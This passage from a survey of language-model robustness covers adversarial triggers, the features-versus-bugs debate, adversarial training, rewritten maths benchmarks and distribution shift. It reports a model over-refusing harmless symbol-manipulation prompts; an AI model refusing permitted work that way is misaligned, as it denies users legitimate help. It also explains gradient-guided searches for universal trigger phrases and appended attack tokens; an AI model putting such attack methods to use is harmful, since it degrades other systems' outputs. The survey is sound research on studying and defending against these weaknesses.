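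Models also did badly on the examples that survived. ELECTRA's average score fell from 93.2 on GLUE to 41.7 on AdvGLUE, while DeBERTa, the best of the ten models and training methods tested, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. These scores show that the weaknesses carry over to models the attacks had not targeted. But most of the test consists of edits selected because they caused errors in similar models, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary text.

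### One trigger for every input

TextFooler starts afresh with each sentence. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single phrase that would cause the same wrong answer on any input. Their search minimizes the average loss for a chosen wrong answer over a large set of examples:

trigger = argmin of the average of L(wrong answer, f(trigger + x)) over all x

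The program begins with a dummy phrase such as "the the the" and replaces its words one position at a time. To avoid testing the whole vocabulary, it uses the gradient g to estimate how each swap would change the loss. If the current word has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, the change is roughly (e′ − e) · g. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e = (0.2, 0.5) and g = (3, −1). A candidate at (−0.4, 0.3) would change the loss by about −1.6, and one at (0.1, 0.9) by about −0.7, so the first looks better. The estimate is rough over such large jumps, so the program can keep several candidates and compare their actual losses.

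For one sentiment classifier, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Placing these words before positive film reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express an opinion, such as "terrible", from the search.

On SNLI, adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis reduced three models' accuracy on entailment examples from around 90% to 0.5% or less. "Nobody" is not an entirely fair test, since a reader might take it as negating the sentence, but "championship", which negates nothing, also reduced their accuracy to below 1%.

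The SNLI triggers closely matched the telltale words that Gururangan and colleagues had found by auditing the dataset. Wallace and colleagues could also attack the models without a search. They added words with a high PMI for contradiction, such as "no" and "tv", to entailment examples, and one model's accuracy fell below 4%, which shows that the models were using these cues. Triggers worked much less well on contradiction examples, where accuracy fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because the models answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, as results on HANS suggest, and a fixed trigger can't create that overlap for every pair.

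For SQuAD, the researchers placed a trigger phrase containing a false answer before each passage. The "where" trigger, for example, surrounded "new york" with a few question words and punctuation marks. BiDAF gave exactly the planted answer to 46.7% of "where" questions, 48.3% of "who" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the rate rose to 100% for "where" and "who" and to 96% for "why". The model apparently picked text that resembled a place or a person, and the rest of the question only partly protected it from the trigger. Unlike on SNLI, common word associations could not fully explain why these triggers worked.

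People and filters can easily notice a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that fool classifiers but look natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim for sentiment analysis.

### Features that people do not use

Changes that seem meaningless to people can fool a model, and the same changes often fool other models too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this happens because the changes alter patterns that really do predict the label but that people do not use.

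"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number, with the label y being +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most harmful small change to each input. Suppose one feature has an average of 0.8, which small changes can lower by up to 0.1, and another has an average of 0.3, which they can lower by up to 0.5. In the worst case, the first feature's average is still 0.7, but the second's falls to −0.2, so it points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both features because both help predict the label on unaltered inputs.

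To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it imperceptibly until an existing classifier classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new classifier on such images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They chose the new labels at random in one version and gave every class a fixed substitute in the other, so that all the dogs were labelled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible shapes in the second version would classify real dogs as cats and do worse than chance.

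| Training images | CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Since the visible content would have led the model to wrong answers, the 43.7% accuracy must come from the imperceptible changes. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that such leakage is possible, but note that the fixed version rules it out.

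In the most important reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial images without adding useful features to them, by searching for changes that fooled one classifier but none of ten others trained on the same data. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with each class relabelled as the next. The last column gives the share of test images that the new classifier labelled as the next class, as expected if it had learned from the visible content.

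| Type of alteration | Fools a newly trained classifier | Correct label after relabelled training | Substitute label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Adversarial examples can thus also be bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule this out. They add that the alterations without useful features failed to fool other classifiers, which fits their view that attacks work across classifiers because of shared features.

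These experiments used images, so they bear less directly on text. SNLI's telltale words fit the account well, because "sleeping" predicts a contradiction in new SNLI examples too, although nobody would use it as evidence. TextFooler's results suggest a mixture of such features and bugs specific to one model. When Jin and colleagues gave altered IMDb reviews to models other than the one under attack, those models still classified 75–90% of them correctly, which looks more like bugs. For altered SNLI pairs, they classified only 49–68% correctly. This may be because the models share SNLI's artifacts, but edits that changed the right answer would also lower the other models' measured accuracy.

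There are other doubts about the account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes the features as incomprehensible to people, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people guessed the computer's label well above chance for most of the adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them fully apart. The account also does not explain why training favours some predictive features over others, which a later section discusses as simplicity bias.

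If Ilyas and colleagues are right, changing the data should change how vulnerable a model is. They tested this by altering training images to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on these images produced a much more robust classifier. But they needed a robust classifier to make the images, so this does not show that collecting more varied data would have the same effect.

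### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models resist these attacks better. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion, on tasks such as detecting spam and classifying film reviews. Their main attack was a gradient-guided search for ten tokens to append to each input. They counted only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack.

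Increasing model size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On IMDb reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the model easier to fool. Size made no difference when the task was to judge whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second. The gap between small and large models was narrower for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia, and Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset is part of the reason. They did not test this, and the two model families differ in other ways.

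Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, the researchers ran the attack on 200 examples against the current model, added the altered examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Jin and colleagues had achieved a far smaller gain by retraining BERT once on TextFooler examples, which raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

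The protection extended to a weaker search method that was not used in training. It transferred less well when the attack put its tokens in a new position, as had also happened with models trained on AddSent. When the attack placed its tokens 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, but small models kept much less. When it placed them at the start, no model was well protected.

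Attackers can also search for longer. Their success rate rose smoothly with the computing power they used, so a model's accuracy under attack depends on how much the attacker used. For a model of a given size, the attacker gained if both attacker and defender doubled their computing power. This advantage was smaller for larger models, and Howe and colleagues think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

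### More time to reason

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that many kinds of attack succeeded less often when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini used more computation to reason before answering. In many cases the success rate approached zero, although there were important exceptions. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, so the gain came from reasoning alone. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old.

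*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that more reasoning also makes smaller open-weight models more robust, but found that it made models less robust when the intermediate steps were exposed.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning improves robustness more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. In its experiments, reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust, and differences in model size did not explain the pattern. If the hypothesis is correct, training on attacked examples would make the model more robust and also make its reasoning more effective.

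## Rewritten problems and unfamiliar task framings

Researchers study how ordinary rewording affects a model's performance by taking a well-known test, changing every problem by a fixed rule, and comparing the model's answers before and after. An automated search can't show this effect because it looks for the inputs on which the model does worst.

### One arithmetic problem, three rewrites

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems that developers have long used to test language models. In one problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

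Changing Sophie to Maria and the nephew to a cousin doesn't affect the calculation. Changing the numbers to 45, 27 and 38, with a total of 230, keeps the steps the same but changes the answer to 120. A model that had memorized "14" would fail, but the arithmetic is also slightly harder. Adding the clause "five of the blocks are a little scratched" leaves the answer at 14, unless the reader decides that scratched blocks don't count.

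As in the tests with pseudo-words, a model's total score can stay the same even when its answers to individual problems change, so researchers also count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

A drop in the score has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Control that can rule it out |
|---|---|
| Contamination: the original problems were in the training data | Replace the originals with unpublished problems of equal difficulty, written after training, and see whether the drop remains |
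| Harder arithmetic: the new numbers are more difficult | Keep the numbers the same size, or let a program do the sums |
| Ambiguous rewriting: the new wording allows another answer | Have people solve the rewritten problems |
| No general method: the model can solve only some versions | Try many versions of one problem several times each, and see whether accuracy is equally high on all of them |

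Contamination inflates the score on the original problems, so the score on the rewritten problems is more accurate. A model that has memorized an answer may also lack a general method for solving the problem.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which a team at Apple first released in 2024. The team turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems each. Each prompt included eight solved examples, and the models wrote out a chain of thought before answering.

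The table shows average accuracy for six of the 25 models, all small by current standards.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
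| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |

Changing only the names did no harm, and five of the six models scored slightly higher. Changing only the numbers lowered four of the scores. With both changed, five models scored lower than on the original problems, but the stronger GPT-4o fell only from 95.0 to 94.9.

Harder arithmetic may explain part of the loss. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that they kept the numbers close to those in GSM8K and that the models could handle the arithmetic. But their printed template for Sophie's problem draws the total from 100 to 499 and the answer from 85 to 199, whereas the original values were 62 and 14. Arithmetic can't explain all of the loss, because Phi-3-medium lost nothing when only the numbers changed and 6.5 points when the names changed too, and new names don't make the arithmetic harder. The model would show this pattern if it partly recognized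 the original problems, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as a possible cause.

They also treat the variation between the 50 test sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and its best and worst sets differed by more than 12. But any solver that makes mistakes will vary on sets of 100 problems. If a student solves each problem with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation is

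√(p(1 − p) / 100)

With p = 0.791, Gemma-2-9B's average, this is 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The model varied less than that, so its variation shows only that it didn't fail on exactly the same templates every time.

The average drop is better evidence, but it depends on the baseline. Llama-3-8B scored 0.6 points higher on the rewritten problems than on the 100 originals, yet the paper's chart of drops shows a loss of 1.3 points, apparently because the chart uses the whole GSM8K test as its baseline. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was above the centre of the scores on the rewritten sets. If each model were independently as likely to fall above the centre as below it, at least 21 would fall above it about once in 2,200 tries. But the models all answered the same 100 originals, so slightly easier numbers in those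 problems would have raised every model's score.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that do affect the answer, such as a further discount on a phone call. Adding two of these clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 88.0% and Gemma-2-9B's from 79.1% to 41.8%. This tests the effect of difficulty, because the longer problems take more work for anyone to solve.

### Clauses that may or may not matter

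The largest drops in accuracy came from adding clauses meant to be irrelevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The official answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on problems with such clauses was lower than on GSM8K by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 65.7 for Phi-3-mini.

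Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations by matching patterns from their training data. To see whether examples would help, they put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, in the prompt. Phi-3-medium's accuracy hardly changed, from 29.4% to 30.2%, but that of the much weaker Gemma-2B rose from 4.7% to 48.3%. Gemma-2B may simply have copied the steps in the examples.

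The kiwi mistake may come from a reasonable reading of the problem. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader might assume that the small kiwis shouldn't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the same style, which gave 945 usable problems. These produced almost the same drop in accuracy as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged the added clause to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

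The 117 problems are enough to detect a drop of 30 points, but perhaps not one of a few points. The filter is a bigger concern, because GPT-5.5 may have removed some fair but tempting distractors along with the ambiguous ones. For example, it rejected a remark that bags of the same product held 8 kilograms "last season", which many people would consider irrelevant. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two often disagreed, but the drops were close to zero with either selection. Having people solve the rejected problems would show how many were ambiguous.

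### Newer models on rewritten mathematics

Newer models lose very little accuracy when only the names and numbers in a problem change. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and the original problems they were based on. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions. It went from right to wrong on 18 problems and from wrong to right on 5. The 1,000 problems came from only 100 templates, so a few difficult templates could account for most of the 18 new errors.

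Kutakh also had the model write a program for each problem and let a computer do the calculations. If harder arithmetic had caused the loss, this should have reduced it, but the loss was 1.7 points with one program per problem and 1.4 when the model wrote and ran its code in steps. Arithmetic is therefore an unlikely cause, though differences this small are hard to measure. Contamination is harder to exclude, because GSM-Symbolic was already public when Anthropic trained the model.

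Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the test's official answers. In one problem, Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long and flowers that grow 12 inches wide, and must leave 1.5 feet between them. Pat owns 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. The official answer, $342, comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. The model answered about $162, which allows 2.5 feet per flower. The most careful answer is $168, since 45 flowers and the 44 gaps between them fill the bed exactly. The model was marked wrong on both the original and rewritten versions, so this problem lowered both scores without affecting the drop between them.

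Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tried a wider range of changes on the same 100 seed problems. A language model wrote 5,673 rewrites, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of them, for example because the meaning had changed. Golsefid scored the models by stability, which gives more weight to larger changes:

stability = Σ cᵢdᵢ / Σ dᵢ

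Here cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and dᵢ is the share of the text that changed. A model that solves a problem with 10% of its text changed but fails one with 40% changed has 50% accuracy and 20% stability. The table gives stability as a percentage, with ordinary accuracy in the first row.

| Type of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
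| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Only conflicting instructions, such as a command to ignore part of the problem, had much effect on the two strongest models, both from 2025. GPT-4o-mini lost more than 20 points when irrelevant sentences were added, so these were still a problem for some small models.

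All four models did badly when the rewrite made a problem impossible. They should have pointed out the impossible premise, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so only 7–8% of the time, and Phi-4-mini 47%. In most of the other cases, they worked through the arithmetic and gave a number, which is another case of overstability. Golsefid's prompt asked for a final number, which may have made the models less likely to point out the impossible premise, but they pointed out missing information more than 90% of the time under the same instruction.

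*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for olympiad problems. It analyses data from a competition to predict whether a model that solved a problem would still solve it after a rewrite. The organizers counted an answer as fragile if any type of rewrite lowered the model's accuracy by at least 25 points. Across eight systems, adding a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem caused a drop of that size in 43% of cases, while surface changes such as typos did so in 10% or less. These figures are based on only seven problems.

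In a separate test with 164 contradictory problems that people had checked, the small model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B identified the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them. Rewrites that preserve the answer can also lower scores. On MATH, another collection of competition problems, a type of rewrite called "domain" lowered an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score by at least 25 points on 86% of the problems it had solved.

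### Family puzzles

Harder arithmetic is easier to rule out as the cause of a model's errors when a problem needs almost no arithmetic. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle with no number above seven. It asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

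A 2023 version of GPT-4 attempted four versions of a problem, each with different numbers, 60 times each. It was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. If its true accuracy were 50% on both, chance would typically move each measured rate by only about 6 points, so chance can't explain the gap. A single pass through GSM-Symbolic can't rule out chance in this way, because the model attempts each version only once.

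To find which step caused the failures, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same family, in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models answered all of these consistently, so they could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. They failed when they had to combine these steps from the brother's point of view. A version about friends, worded to make clear who was friends with whom, produced similar swings in accuracy. Given these controls, the best explanation is that the models tested lacked a general method.

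Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better on average but still varied strongly between versions of some puzzles. The study came out in January 2026, but these models date from early 2025, so it isn't evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. A current model's success on the original puzzle wouldn't show that it is robust either, because it may have seen the puzzle in training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of the puzzle raised its accuracy from zero to a high level, and Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published puzzle had leaked into the training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested on older and newer versions. Training a model from scratch on known data avoids this uncertainty, as in the "mirage" experiments on step-by-step reasoning described later. Other researchers have looked for the neurons involved when an answer flips.

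### Common and uncommon tasks

A rewrite can also change the rules of a task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues paired familiar tasks with counterfactual versions that change one usual assumption. They asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, to handle Python code in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

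Adding in base 9 works like adding in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. For 47 + 35, the last digits sum to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 gives 8, and the answer is 83 instead of 82. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 but much worse in base 9. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rules. On most tasks the models still beat random guessing under the changed rules, which suggests that their method was partly general. People would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, so some loss is normal, and it is more informative to compare the models with people who have time to check their work.

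McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave a reason for this pattern in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Since pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, they expected accuracy to depend on how common a task is and how probable its answer is, even when neither should matter. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which turns "dog" into "qbt", is common online, and GPT-4 decoded it much better than rarer shifts that are no harder to undo.

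The answer's probability also affected accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words, although the decoding procedure is the same. A model unsure of a few letters can fill them in by guessing a plausible sentence, which works only if the message is plausible. People sensibly guess from context too, and it would be hard to call this a fault if the model did it only when it couldn't decode the letters.

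In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder version of the task, in which they had to decode a text and then solve the mathematics in it. The researchers disguised problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, interleaving two problems, or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt included instructions for undoing every disguise except the simplest, double negation. The numbers and the mathematics stayed the same, and a program could recover the originals exactly, so harder arithmetic and ambiguous rewriting are unlikely to explain any drop in accuracy.

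GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the disguises and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. The open-weight models did much worse. Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B 53%, and the largest average loss was 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and refusals aren't evidence that it couldn't solve the problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its rules.

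The layout of the text could greatly affect even a strong model's performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B's solve rate fell from 16% to about 1%.

Some of these losses come from the extra work of decoding. Scrambling the letters also produces combinations of tokens that the model has rarely seen. The researchers call the disguises trivial for a person with pen and paper, but give no human scores. They counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on one disguise and got every problem wrong, so it may often have reached that limit.

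Golikov and colleagues studied reasoning without the decoding by giving models several ordinary problems in a row and scoring only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on the last problem than when they solved it alone. While working on it, some of them gave 10–16.5% of their attention in the middle and later layers to the earlier problems, which suggests that a model's own finished work can distract it. The experiment doesn't show how often models failed to decode the disguised problems. Having the models write out the decoded text and scoring it separately would show that.

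### Facts and theorems in another form

A model may also know a fact but fail to produce it when the question changes. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one of which was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They asked 13 models several questions about each fact and repeated each question eight times.

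A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counted as known if the model could usually answer four questions about it without that text. Two questions asked for the second part of the fact (where did Oasis first play?) and two asked for the first part (who first played at the Boardwalk?), with the questions in each pair worded differently.

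The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% directly and 11–12% even after reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to store 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though the tests were equally hard. Results on the same fact aren't independent, so the actual effect is smaller than this, but the gap still overstates how much the models have stored and can't recall.

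Comparisons between types of question avoid this problem. Rewording the questions made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing them did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74.0% in reverse, and reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognize the right answer but were less able to produce it. The gap between rare and popular facts was larger. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

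Mathematical theorems allow more drastic rewrites. *TREAT* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tests whether models can name a theorem from a formula. The formula might replace "a is at most b" with the equivalent statement that b = a + s for some nonnegative number s. On 960 such items, GPT-5.4 Pro named the right theorem 60.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.5% and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B 52.8%.

All six models had identified the 160 theorems as familiar. But Mazdarani and Toxtli did not score the models on the same theorems in their standard form, so the results don't show how much the rewriting reduced accuracy. Some models may also guess more often than others. GPT-OSS 120B scored only 11.2%, and in 86.6% of cases it named no theorem.

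### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025 researchers disagreed over whether a reported failure was caused by the models or by the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit. The researchers saw this as a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

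One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, and the models had to write out every move. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it has a 36% chance of completing 10 disks without a mistake and almost no chance with 15. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model applies the correct method almost perfectly. Nezhurina and colleagues cite this mixture of length and difficulty as a reason for keeping their own puzzles short.

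A reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the test for the models' failures. It argued that the longest solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits, and that models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. It also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, yet the test counted the models' answers to them as failures.

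*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiments with corrections. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. The eight-disk solution has only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens at ten tokens per move, so the output limit can't explain the failure.

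## Comparing models on naturally shifted data

Researchers can test models on unaltered text from another source instead of rewriting a benchmark. For example, they can test a model trained on film reviews on restaurant reviews. The results are closer to what users would see, but the new text usually differs from the original in several ways at once. Comparing many models on the same new text helps, because a harder test should lower every model's score.

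### Seven datasets and thirteen models

The claim that diverse pretraining data makes language models more robust goes back largely to *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020). They created shifts by pairing or splitting seven datasets:

- SST-2 and IMDb, which contain short reviews by film critics and longer ones by ordinary viewers;
- Yelp restaurant reviews, split by cuisine;
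- Amazon reviews, split by type of product;
- STS-B, where a model rates how similar two sentences are, split into headlines, other news sentences, photo captions and video captions;
- ReCoRD, a reading test, split into CNN and Daily Mail articles;
- MultiNLI, split into telephone calls, letters and face-to-face conversations.

They trained each model on one source and tested it on others. The simplest of the thirteen models counted words. Several used word2vec or GloVe, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers learned from a large corpus. Some of these fed the numbers into an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time. The rest included five pretrained Transformers, the network design behind BERT and most later language models.

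In the most quoted result, an LSTM trained on photo captions scored 75.7 on photo captions and 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3. (Scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.) This was RoBERTa's best result on STS-B, but its score fell 15.8 points from headlines to other news sentences.

These gaps compare one model's scores on two different tests, so they also reflect how hard each test is. On ReCoRD, for example, BERT Large scored 7.4 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN when trained on CNN, but 4.3 points higher on CNN than on the Daily Mail when trained on the Daily Mail, because the Daily Mail questions were harder. The table rearranges the published scores so that each cell compares two models on the same test. The first score is for a model trained on the same source as the test, and the second is for one trained on the other source.

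| Test | Other training source | LSTM with word2vec | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions | Photo captions | 85.9 → 38.3 | 93.9 → 90.5 | 94.9 → 94.3 |
| Photo captions | Video captions | 75.7 → 45.6 | 92.8 → 86.8 | 94.2 → 90.4 |
| News sentences | Headlines | 46.7 → −1.9 | 81.6 → 63.6 | 86.8 → 75.5 |
| Headlines | News sentences | 66.2 → 10.3 | 88.3 → 71.7 | 91.3 → 83.9 |
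| IMDb | SST-2 | 89.9 → 78.0 | 92.9 → 88.3 | 94.3 → 92.8 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 87.5 → 63.7 | 93.6 → 88.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| CNN | Daily Mail | not tested | 67.2 → 65.5 | 71.5 → 73.0 |
| Daily Mail | CNN | not tested | 61.2 → 59.8 | 73.0 → 72.2 |

The main finding still holds. In every row that includes the LSTM, its performance fell far more than either Transformer's, and RoBERTa's performance fell less than BERT Large's in all eight rows.

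The other three datasets showed much smaller effects. BERT Base, trained on telephone calls, scored 81.4% on calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On Yelp, the scores of some older models fell no more than those of the new ones. An LSTM trained on reviews of American restaurants fell from 88.0% to 87.2% on Chinese ones, and RoBERTa fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. On Amazon, BERT performed well when trained on men's clothing and tested on women's, but poorly when trained on baby clothing and tested on music.

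Larger versions of BERT and its more compact relative ALBERT did not have smaller gaps. On the same tests, BERT Large's performance fell at least as much as BERT Base's in seven of the eight comparisons.

Hendrycks and colleagues also report that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. On ReCoRD, the distilled model DistilBERT scored 10.2 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN after training on CNN, while BERT Base scored 6.6 points lower. Most of each drop occurred because the Daily Mail test is harder. On that same test, training on CNN instead of the Daily Mail lowered DistilBERT's score by 1.9 points and BERT Base's by 1.5. On the CNN test, switching the training source lowered DistilBERT's score slightly less than BERT Base's. The ReCoRD results are therefore weak evidence that distillation reduces robustness.

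### How much the diversity claim rests on

The case for diverse data rests mainly on RoBERTa doing better than BERT Large. The two models are nearly the same size, but RoBERTa's corpus was larger and more varied. RoBERTa was also trained for longer, in larger batches, and without one of BERT's two pretraining tasks. Any of these changes could have helped. Because the corpus was both larger and more varied, the comparison also can't separate the effect of variety from that of size.

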